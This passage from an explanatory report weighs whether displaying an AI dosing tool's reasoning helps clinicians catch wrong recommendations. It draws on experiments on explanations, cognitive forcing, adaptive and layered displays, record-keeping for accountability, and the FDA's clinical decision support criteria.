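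Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a related conclusion mathematically. They consider an ideal decision-maker who knows all the facts of a case and the AI's prediction, and makes the best possible use of them. They prove that this person gains nothing from an explanation computed from those facts and that prediction, because it adds no information. Explanations can help real people only because people overlook information or can't work out what it means.

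Before building an explanation, a designer can estimate its maximum benefit by comparing the best decisions possible using the facts of each case with the best single policy for everyone. In an example using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated this maximum improvement at roughly 25%. If the maximum is tiny, no explanation will help much. Even if it is large, an explanation may not help people achieve it. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

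### Evidence and argument in recent tests

Newer experiments also suggest that an argument for an answer is less useful than evidence people can check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. A written explanation raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

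Mishra and colleagues also tried showing the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. People then accepted more correct advice, but their rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. They became more willing to follow the AI when its two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. In a real tool, agreement might be a useful sign, so showing the separate assessments could do less harm.

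Citing sources seems to work better than giving an explanation alone. A citation makes an answer easier to check, while a fluent argument may only make it sound more authoritative. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment on answers from language models, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or when their explanations contained visible contradictions.

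People still have to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to choose between using an AI's verdict on a factual claim and doing more research. Two evidence documents for each claim were one click away on the same screen. Of the people given no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking, though they didn't significantly change how often people used a wrong verdict. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

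More accurate models may make it harder to catch errors by reading justifications. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how well readers, mostly other language models, could tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its justifications. The most accurate models tended to give the least helpful justifications, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, but adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check, did.

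Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students who were good at mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference and the group are both small, but these students could already check the answers themselves, so the justifications had little to add.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) introduces a type of explanation based on how much information reveals about the real outcome, not just about the AI's prediction. It led to better decisions than a standard explanation did.

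### The value of a display, case by case

A doctor can weigh the seconds it takes to read the reasoning panel against the chance of finding an error. A hospital deciding whether to display the panel also has to consider that it may change how often doctors reject good advice.

In the 1990s, engineers worked out how to value the information displayed to the NASA Mission Control staff who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) defines the value of showing a piece of information as how much it improves the action that follows. The value is zero if the person would have done the same thing anyway. The method also accounts for the harm from any delay while the person reads.

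The same idea gives a formula for showing the reasoning behind one recommendation:

V = p × ΔD × W − (1 − p) × ΔR × G − t × s

- V is the net value of showing the reasoning, compared with not showing it.
- p is the error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- ΔD is the increase in the share of wrong recommendations that users reject.
- W is the harm avoided each time a user rejects a wrong recommendation.
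- ΔR is the increase in the share of right recommendations that users reject. It is negative if they accept more of them.
- G is the harm done each time a user rejects a right recommendation.
- t is the number of seconds the display adds to each case.
- s is the value of one of those seconds in other work.

The harms and the time have to be measured in the same unit, such as money or hours of staff time. W is less than the full harm of the wrong dose if the doctor replaces that dose with another bad one. The value of t can be negative, because some displays speed people up, as the fuller one did in the vehicle task.

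### A thousand recommendations

Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. Users catch 30% of the errors without the reasoning and 45% with it. The reasoning takes ten seconds to read and doesn't affect how often users reject correct advice. These numbers are invented, and the 15-percentage-point rise is larger than most of the experiments with operators and clinicians found.

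With the reasoning displayed, users catch nine of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of six. Reading the display 1,000 times at 10 seconds each takes nearly three hours, or about 56 minutes for each extra catch.

Suppose the hospital can identify the 10% of cases that contain 60% of the errors, and shows the reasoning only for those. The table compares this with showing it for every case, and with a less reliable tool.

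| Where the reasoning appears | Wrong recommendations there | Extra errors caught | Reading time | Time per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, 2% wrong | 20 | 3 | 10,000 seconds | 56 minutes |
| The riskiest 100 cases | 12 | 1.8 | 1,000 seconds | 9 minutes |
| The other 900 cases | 8 | 1.2 | 9,000 seconds | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| All 1,000 cases, 20% wrong | 200 | 30 | 10,000 seconds | 5.6 minutes |

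Always showing the reasoning with the less reliable tool takes less effort per error caught than even selectively showing it with the more reliable one. Always showing it therefore makes most sense for a tool that is often wrong.

With the better tool, a hospital that would spend 50 hours of staff time to prevent one wrong dose, as in the earlier example, should show the panel for all 1,000 cases. Selective display takes 9 minutes per error caught, compared with 56 for the always-on display, but it misses 1.2 errors that the always-on display would catch. Catching those additional errors takes about two hours each, which is little time to spend if a wrong dose could kill someone.

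That conclusion depends on people reading the thousandth panel as carefully as the first. If constant exposure reduced the improvement from 15 percentage points to 9, the always-on display would catch 1.8 extra errors, the same as the selective one, but take ten times as long. If the improvement fell below 9 points, the always-on display would catch fewer. Selective display is therefore easier to justify if it keeps people reading carefully than if it only saves time. It also requires a reliable way to identify the risky cases.

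Doctors may spend much more time following up on the reasoning than reading it. Suppose that 5% of the right recommendations also rest on an old test result that turns out not to matter, and that the doctor spends ten minutes investigating each one. That is 49 cases and more than eight hours of work, which raises the time spent per extra catch from 56 minutes to about 3 hours 40 minutes.

The display could also make users warier of good advice. If they rejected an additional 1% of the 980 correct recommendations, they would turn down about ten correct doses while catching three wrong ones. Even ignoring the time, the display is worthwhile only if rejecting a wrong dose does over three times as much good as rejecting a correct one does harm.

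### If users catch no more errors

In many of the experiments, the reasoning didn't help people reject wrong advice, so ΔD was about zero. In those cases, showing the reasoning can help only by saving time or by getting people to accept correct advice more often.

The more right advice people reject without seeing the reasoning, the more showing it can help. The car buyers had rejected about 30% of the right advice, and explanations led them to accept 35 more right recommendations per 1,000 cases. But if doctors already accept 99% of the dosing tool's 980 right doses, they reject only about ten. A panel that halved this number would save five right doses, and doctors would spend 34 minutes reading for each one saved. Even then, the benefit might be small, because a doctor who rejects a right dose may choose one close to it.

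This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments tested people who had used a nearly perfect tool for years. The arithmetic suggests the same panel could help newcomers more. If new doctors accept only 80% of the right doses, halving their rejections of right doses would save 98 such doses per 1,000 cases.

### Why high stakes don't settle the question

The risk of a fatal error is often given as a reason to always show the reasoning, but it justifies the display only if the display helps users catch more errors. In the formula, a deadlier error means a larger W, but W is multiplied by ΔD. If the display helps users catch more errors, a large enough W justifies almost any amount of reading. If it has no effect on how many they catch, W makes no difference. If it makes wrong advice more convincing, higher stakes make it more harmful. For example, if the share of wrong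 advice that doctors reject fell by six percentage points, roughly the drop that Mishra and colleagues found with separate assessments, doctors would accept about one more wrong dose per 1,000 recommendations from the 2% tool.

High stakes usually raise the other losses too. A patient who could die from the wrong dose may also die without the right one, and ten seconds matter more beside an unstable patient than in a routine clinic. If W, G and s all become ten times larger, so does V, but a display that did harm before still does harm.

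The Shuttle engineers could lose the spacecraft if they let a faulty engine keep firing, but if they shut an engine down too early because of a false alarm, the crew might have to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry treated reading time as another danger, because a fault could get worse while an engineer read the screen.

Higher stakes can also make people check more carefully, as they did in the maze study and in the experiment by Loft and colleagues. But people who check more carefully can catch an error only if the panel contains something that reveals it.

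## Ways to show reasoning only when it is needed

A hospital that wants to show the reasoning only in risky cases needs a way to identify them. Doctors can open the reasoning panel when a dose looks doubtful, or the software can open it when it detects a possible problem. The hospital can also change the steps of the decision, for example by asking doctors to choose a dose before they see the tool's recommendation.

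### Letting the user choose

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* is the most direct test of an on-demand display. Monica Tatasciore's group let students choose how much reasoning to see in the vehicle task. In both versions of the test, the Recommender was right 80% of the time. In the first, before seeing any advice, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then picked the simpler or the fuller display. In the second, 88 students started each mission with the simpler display and could click for the fuller one at any time. Every student also did some missions with each display fixed.

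The students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first version and 43% in the second, or about 41% overall, although it took only a click. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it and 16 always did.

In the first version, participants mostly chose the fuller display for missions that looked hard, which they had rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Risk made little difference. They chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions, where a mistake lost them more of their bonus, and on 37% of low-risk ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

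Having the choice didn't make the students more accurate. In the first version, they accepted 88% of correct advice with the simpler display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when they could choose. Neither the correct rejection rate nor sensitivity differed significantly among the three conditions, and results were similar in the second version. In the first version, students also rated their workload higher after choosing, but in the second they didn't.

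This is weak evidence against on-demand displays. The fuller display didn't significantly improve sensitivity in this study even when it was fixed, so the students had little to lose by leaving it closed. When the group pooled these two experiments with its four earlier ones, the fixed fuller display did improve sensitivity, but through higher hit rates rather than more correct rejections.

The way the students chose is more worrying for the hospital, because they asked for more reasoning when a mission looked hard for them, and advice can be wrong even when a mission is easy for a person. In the first version, they had to choose before seeing the advice, so they couldn't ask for more reasoning in response to advice that looked odd. The doctor with the old kidney result has an ordinary patient and an ordinary-looking dose, so the doctor probably wouldn't open an on-demand panel. The researchers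 suspect that people can't always judge difficulty or their own ability well enough to know when they need help. They couldn't check whether students did better on the missions where they opened the fuller display, because those missions were also harder.

On-demand displays may still save time. In an earlier vehicle experiment the group describes, people who could request information as needed did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

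### Letting the software choose

If users can't tell which cases need checking, the software may be able to flag them. The table applies some possible triggers to the overdose in the hospital example.

| What opens the panel | Would it open for the old kidney result? |
|---|---|
| The tool's confidence is low | No. The tool computes 96% confidence from the old result. |
| The inputs are unusual | No. A kidney function of 62 is common. |
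| The doctor disagrees | Only if the doctor has worked out a dose independently. |
| The supplier has changed the software | Only if the error happens to fall soon after an update. |
| A test result is more than a week old | Yes, if someone thought to write this rule. |

Low confidence is the obvious trigger for opening the reasoning panel, but the panel would then stay closed when the tool is confidently wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, so their high-confidence predictions are often wrong. Opening the panel at higher confidence levels too would catch more of these errors, but it would also show the reasoning for more good recommendations, until the panel was open nearly all the time.

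A panel that usually stays closed could also make people less careful. In the vehicle task, people rejected wrong advice less often when a label showed that the Recommender was highly confident. Doctors might likewise take a closed panel as a sign that the dose is fine.

In the earlier example of a thousand recommendations, 12 of the 20 errors are in the riskiest 100 cases. Users catch 30% of errors without the reasoning and 45% with it.

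| Display | How carefully users check cases where the panel is closed | Errors caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | As before (30% caught) | 6 |
| Panel for every case | – | 9 |
| Panel for the riskiest 100 cases | As before (30% caught) | 7.8 |
| Panel for the riskiest 100 cases | Less carefully (10% caught) | 6.2 |
| Panel for the riskiest 100 cases | Not at all | 5.4 |

If doctors stop checking whenever the panel is closed, they catch fewer errors with the selective display than with no panel at all. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an experiment on adaptive displays has to count both the errors people miss while the reasoning is hidden and the ones they catch when it appears.

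Rules about particular inputs avoid part of the problem, since a rule about the age of a test works regardless of the tool's confidence level. But they catch only faults that someone has foreseen. If the software can detect that a result is too old, it may be better to have it withhold the recommended dose and ask for a new test than open a panel where the doctor might miss the date.

Researchers don't seem to have tested showing reasoning when an input is unusual or when the software version has changed. A version-change trigger would be simple to build and would prompt doctors to check the reasoning when the tool's past record may no longer apply.

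Users may not like having the software decide when to show explanations. *Less or More* (2025) tested short explanations on very small screens and found that participants preferred explanations that were always on to adaptive ones that came and went inefficiently. The researchers concluded that adaptive displays need better indicators of when the AI is wrong. This is a demanding requirement, because a tool that could reliably detect its own errors could also correct many of them.

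### Displays that respond to trust

The software can also monitor the user's trust and give supporting explanations only when it is low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this design. People rejected good advice less often and made more accurate decisions than they did with no explanations. Explanations that were always shown helped less and sometimes did harm. The researchers suspect that people who always see explanations encounter many misleading ones and stop trusting explanations in general.

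This is some of the better evidence for an adaptive display, but it addresses disuse. The doctor with six years of good experience doesn't distrust the tool, so the explanation would never appear. A display meant to protect that doctor would have to show the explanation when trust is high.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that can show reasoning only when it is needed. In each simulated mission, people searched 15 buildings. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and its recommendations were right 70% of the time. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The robot's report had three transparency levels. The lowest gave its finding and recommendation, the middle one added a bar showing how much danger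 it had sensed, and the highest added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The controller can't observe trust or workload, so it estimates them from whether people follow the advice and how long they take. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, treating trust and workload as either high or low. In the fitted model, someone with high trust follows the advice 97.9% of the time and someone with low trust rejects it 99.7% of the time. Before the first building, the chance that a person has high trust is 87%. If we ignore changes in trust from one building to the next, Bayes' rule gives the updated chance after the person rejects a recommendation:

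(0.87 × 0.021) / (0.87 × 0.021 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 0.12

One rejection lowers the model's estimate of trust from 87% to about 12%, and one acceptance would raise it to almost 100%. The estimate is therefore little more than a record of what the person last did, and it doesn't measure whether their trust was deserved.

The controller then picks the transparency level with the best expected result, according to a score that combines good decisions with speed:

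score = ζ × decision score + (1 − ζ) × speed score

The designer sets ζ. With ζ at 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images because they took too long to examine. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when people's trust was very likely to be high, to stop them from following the robot blindly.

In tests with another 197 people, the controller's results fell between those of the fixed displays. People made the best decisions when the thermal images were always on and responded faster with the lower levels. The controller lets designers trade accuracy for speed, which could be useful in urgent work, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to keep the thermal images always on.

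Unlike a confidence-based trigger, a trust-based trigger can open the panel even when the tool is confidently wrong. But a doctor who accepts 99% of a very reliable tool's doses would look highly trusting on nearly every case, so the controller would show the panel almost every time, like an always-on display. Akash and colleagues' model also used whether the robot's previous recommendation was right, which hospitals often don't learn for days, if ever.

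### Asking for a decision first

Some designs try to get people to think before they accept advice. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and hospitals already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by listing the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

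The three forcing designs were:

- a button that revealed the suggestion and its explanation
- a request for the person's own answer, which they could change after seeing the suggestion
- a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
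| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

People followed a quarter fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with the forcing designs, a larger drop than most displays of reasoning have produced. But people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong than anyone who had its help. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table suggests that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with the forcing designs.

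People found the forcing designs more complex but liked them only slightly less on average, and that small difference could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A hospital that asks staff which display they prefer may therefore choose one that is worse at helping them avoid the AI's mistakes.

The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell from the experiment which would be best for a hospital. The button also hid the suggestion itself, whereas most on-demand displays hide only the reasoning. People who see the recommendation straight away have much less reason to think first. On a ward that uses the dosing tool 200 times a day, a 30-second wait would add 100 minutes in total, though doctors could do other things while they waited.

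Buçinca and colleagues also asked how much each person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it, and from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that wasn't significant. On the easier measure of finding the right ingredient, both groups gained about equally. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that forcing may be more acceptable in high-stakes work because of the kind of people who do it. That is plausible, but a doctor who enjoys effortful thinking may still not want to do it 200 times a day. In *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) treats the conditions under which such designs work in practice as an open question.

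Deciding first doesn't protect people who are easily persuaded to change their answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI disagreed with them and gave a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Across all types of explanation, wrong suggestions misled 40.2% of people without AI experience and 32.3% of those with it.

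Deciding first is particularly attractive for drug doses, because a doctor who works out a dose must look up the kidney result and may notice its date before seeing the tool's recommendation. The intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward chose their own doses first, and would have stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. But if each dose takes two minutes to work out, 200 doses a day would take nearly seven hours of the work the hospital bought the tool to save.

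### Partial explanations and reminders

A milder way to make people think is to give them only part of the explanation and leave them to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Each person got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

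People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, and fewer still when they saw the full explanation. This counts against the idea that people check more carefully when the designer withholds part of the explanation. In tasks like these, the full explanation presumably makes errors easy to see, and a designer who removes part of it may remove the part that contains the error. The result might differ for long explanations that nobody finishes reading.

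Reminders to check carefully have done worse. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, they didn't improve accuracy or make the fuller display more useful. A person can follow such a reminder by looking at the screen longer without knowing what to look for.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs still lead to a single recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that even cognitive forcing explains only the machine's choice and gives people little help with the other options. He proposes "evaluative AI", which makes no recommendation but provides the evidence for and against each option the user considers.

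*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for photographs of skin. For each possible diagnosis, it shows which features of the image count in favour and which count against, using a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | diagnosis) / P(feature | other diagnoses)]

Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other growths. The ratio is 4, so the border has a positive weight and counts as evidence for melanoma. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero. A doctor who suspects a harmless mole would see the border as evidence against that diagnosis, while an explanation of a "harmless" recommendation might have left it out.

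Experiments on whether this helps have had mixed results. In the two reported in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence for each option were more accurate and less prone to overreliance than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, though they made slightly less use of the AI when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes earlier work in which the approach improved decisions without taking longer. Its own experiment, which added a group with no AI and a group with both recommendations and evidence, found no significant improvement, and people engaged little with the evidence.

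*Deciphering Automation Transparency* gives the clearest figures for what people lose without a recommendation. The 142 students in the study did half of their missions with a recommendation and half without.

| | With a recommendation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Time for a correct decision | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Correctly judged whether the supporting information was accurate | 93% | 94% |
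| Rated usability (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 58.5 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Miller would expect people to examine the information better without a recommendation, but here the gain was only about one percentage point. Average workload was about the same.

These averages combine missions where the recommendation was right with the 17.5% where it was wrong. Removing a recommendation should hurt when it is right and might help when it is wrong, so the table doesn't show whether evidence alone protects people from bad advice. With a tool as reliable as the dosing tool, the losses would almost certainly be larger, because the doctor would lose a recommendation that is nearly always right. Evaluative AI makes more sense for a difficult diagnosis, where the doctor has several possibilities to weigh and the software is often mistaken.

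### A short reason with the detail behind it

A layered display shows a brief reason with every recommendation and puts the rest of the reasoning one click away. Clinicians seem to want something like this. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units in 2024 and published the results in May 2026. Half of them asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. They thought explanations mattered most when the patient's case was complex or the situation unfamiliar, and least for routine decisions. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed, which needs little explanation, with diagnosing pneumonia when the patient might have a different lung disease.

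Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust in a new tool and become less important as users gain experience. This would support hiding most of the reasoning from the six-year user. But none of the 14 participants had worked with an AI-driven tool, so they were predicting how their needs would change. They also talked mainly about trust and usefulness rather than catching errors.

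Explanations may also mislead people most in unfamiliar cases. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew the answer to a problem could check the AI without an explanation. Those who were unsure whether they could solve it seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a brief explanation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings said that the explanations helped when they were uncertain and were often conclusive. One of them judged the AI's marks to be 95% correct but performed poorly, which the researchers attributed to misplaced trust. People most want an explanation when they are least able to judge it, so a panel for unfamiliar cases needs to contain facts they can check.

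What goes in the top layer therefore matters a great deal. The experienced doctor would learn nothing new from "Based on weight and kidney function". "Kidney function 62, tested 21 days ago" takes perhaps two seconds to read, or about seven minutes a day across 200 doses, compared with 50 minutes for the whole panel. The rule, the guideline and the confidence figure can go underneath, because they rarely change or are rarely useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* offers some support for being specific, because it found that explanations that referred to particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%.

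Designers shouldn't count on anyone opening the second layer. Warren and colleagues mention experiments in which people clicked on at least one source linked to an AI's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, people opened the evidence less often when a written explanation was on the screen, and the top layer could have the same effect. If the error is in the second layer, such as a weight recorded in pounds instead of kilograms, a reassuring line about a recent kidney test in the top layer might even make the doctor less likely to find it.

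### Combinations that remain untested

Many of these designs could work together. The top line of a layered display could show whichever input is old or out of range. Doctors could work out their own dose for one patient in 20, and the panel could open whenever their dose differed from the tool's. The calculations would take about 20 minutes a day on the ward and keep doctors in practice. The full panel could stay on for new users and for everyone in the weeks after an update, then shrink to a line. No experiments seem to have tested these combinations, or whether experienced users reject as many wrong recommendations with a layered display as with a full panel that is always on.

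Even the separate designs have rarely been tested with the people who would use them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Almost nothing is known about what happens after months of use, when people may find a layered display's top line as easy to ignore as the old panel.

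One reason for the gap is that reliable tools make few errors for researchers to study. A trial needs about 160 wrong recommendations per display to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share that users reject. A tool that errs 2% of the time would have to make about 8,000 recommendations per display to produce that many. A few busy wards could reach that number in several weeks, but someone would still have to find the errors that the doctors missed. Researchers could instead plant wrong doses in simulated cases, recruit doctors who already know the tool well, and test the same doctors again a year later.

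## Accountability and the law on access to reasoning

Even if a long trial found that the dosing tool's panel didn't help doctors catch any more errors, several people would still have cause to ask for the tool's reasoning. The doctor signs the prescription and answers for it. The patient may want to know why the dose was so high. If the patient dies, an investigator has to work out what happened.

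### Who else needs the reasoning

The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that US courts would judge a doctor who used AI mainly by the usual standard of care. On that view, the doctor who prescribed the overdose would probably be liable, because a careful colleague would have used a current kidney result. It seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision whose basis they couldn't examine, so the person who signs has a claim to see that basis first.

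But a panel can make the doctor's position worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Suppose a hospital shows a doctor the panel 200 times a day and leaves no time to read it. After an accident, the hospital's lawyers can point out that the date of the kidney test was on the screen. The doctor's responsibility therefore justifies access to the reasoning only if the hospital gives the doctor enough time to use it.

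A person affected by a decision may want to challenge it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that predicts rearrest, even though its maker kept the method secret. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he couldn't contest a score without knowing how the software produced it. The court replied, in part, that he could check the facts about himself that went into the score.

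Checking the facts behind a recommendation isn't always enough to challenge it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after the risk-assessment software COMPAS rated him high-risk. He found a mistake in one of the answers about him, but he couldn't show that correcting it would have changed his score because he didn't know how much weight the software gave that answer. Besides the list of inputs, he needed to know what his score would have been with the correct answer, while the board could still change its decision.

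Investigators need more detail than the doctor or the patient, but they can wait for it. By the time they start, the laboratory record may contain newer kidney results and the supplier may have replaced the software. The hospital therefore has to save the inputs, the software version, the recommendation and what the screen displayed at the time. If the system uses a language model, the hospital also has to save the exact output, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day. A stored rationale, like a displayed one, may not reflect how the system reached its recommendation, so it may not show what caused the error.

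Storing all this is cheap. If each record takes five kilobytes, 200 recommendations a day come to one megabyte.

Records can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes documents from a pilot in which Medicare, the US health programme for older people, used AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total reached 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of these may have been hard cases that the software was right to pass to a person, but without the records nobody outside the programme could have asked whether the AI should have approved them itself.

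Preserving professional skill is a less convincing reason to show a tool's reasoning. A doctor who sees how the tool reached each dose might stay in practice, but Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found little sign of this in three experiments on food choices (2022). People who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation made better choices than people without help, but learned nothing from them. The same happened when people chose first and saw the AI's answer afterwards. They learned only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to reach the answer themselves. The participants were learning something new, so the results may not apply to doctors trying to keep a skill they already have. Still, the results suggest that occasional practice without the tool would do more for skill than a permanent display of its reasoning.

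| Reason for access | Who needs it | When | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The doctor who signs | Before signing | Inputs and rule, at most one click away |
| Contesting the decision | The patient or defendant | While someone can still change the decision | The facts used, and what would have changed the result |
| Investigation | The hospital, a regulator or a court | Weeks or years later | A complete record |
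| Professional skill | The doctor | In regular practice | Cases to work out unaided |

Only the first of these reasons requires anything on the doctor's screen, and an on-demand display would satisfy it. The others require the hospital to keep good records and let the right people see them.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some writers think medicine should worry much less about reasons and more about results. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because experience and trials have shown that they work. Treatments with a convincing theory behind them, however, have often turned out to be useless or harmful. London argued that hospitals should demand careful proof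 that a system is accurate at a particular task, and use it only for that task. If they insist on an explanation, they may get a less accurate system.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, based on the weaknesses of current explanation methods. A heat map doesn't show which features of the highlighted area the model used, so the doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume they are the ones a doctor would have used. They thought such methods could help developers find faults in a model, but not reassure anyone about an individual patient. They recommended thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals.

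The experiments with clinicians mostly support them, since heat maps, lists of factors and written reasons did little to protect people from wrong advice. But the comparison with drugs has limits, because a dosing tool can change after its trial, while aspirin remains the same chemical.

Proving reliability also takes a lot of evidence. If a tool makes no errors in 3,000 checked recommendations, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000. But if 2% of those patients, or 60 people, had failing kidneys, their 60 correct doses show only that the error rate for patients like them is below about 5%. A doctor treating such a patient has much weaker evidence than the overall figure suggests.

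London's own condition, that hospitals use a system only where somebody has tested it, is a reason to display some of the inputs. If the developers tested the dosing tool only with kidney results from the same week, nobody has shown that it works with a result from three weeks ago. A person or a piece of software has to check in each case that the conditions of the test still hold. A doctor who does this needs to see the date of the kidney result but doesn't need to know how the model works.

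A tool's reliability also does little to help someone contest a decision. A tool that is right about 99.9% of people may still have had the wrong facts about the person contesting it. The right recommendation can also depend on what a person values. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall objected in 2019 to systems that rank cancer treatments by how long patients survive, because some patients would accept a shorter life with less suffering. A trial can show that the ranking is accurate, but a patient has to know what it is based on to disagree with it.

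### The FDA's test for clinical software

US law treats openness about reasoning and official review as alternatives. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical software doesn't count as a medical device, which frees it from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how the agency interprets the law. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria come from the Act, and software has to meet all of them:

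- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results in the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

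For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data they used to develop it and how well it did in testing. All of this can go in the labelling, so a user may have to look for it in the accompanying documents. The output itself should give relevant information about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

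One of the FDA's examples is similar to the dosing panel. The software uses a lung disease patient's age and average daily step count to suggest possible follow-up. It meets the criterion partly because it identifies both inputs and displays the date of the measurement. It also shows limitations, such as days with no step count.

The FDA says developers should avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available as appropriate. A layered display would do this.

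Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion however much reasoning it displays, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review that reasoning. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is software that looks for signs of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote.

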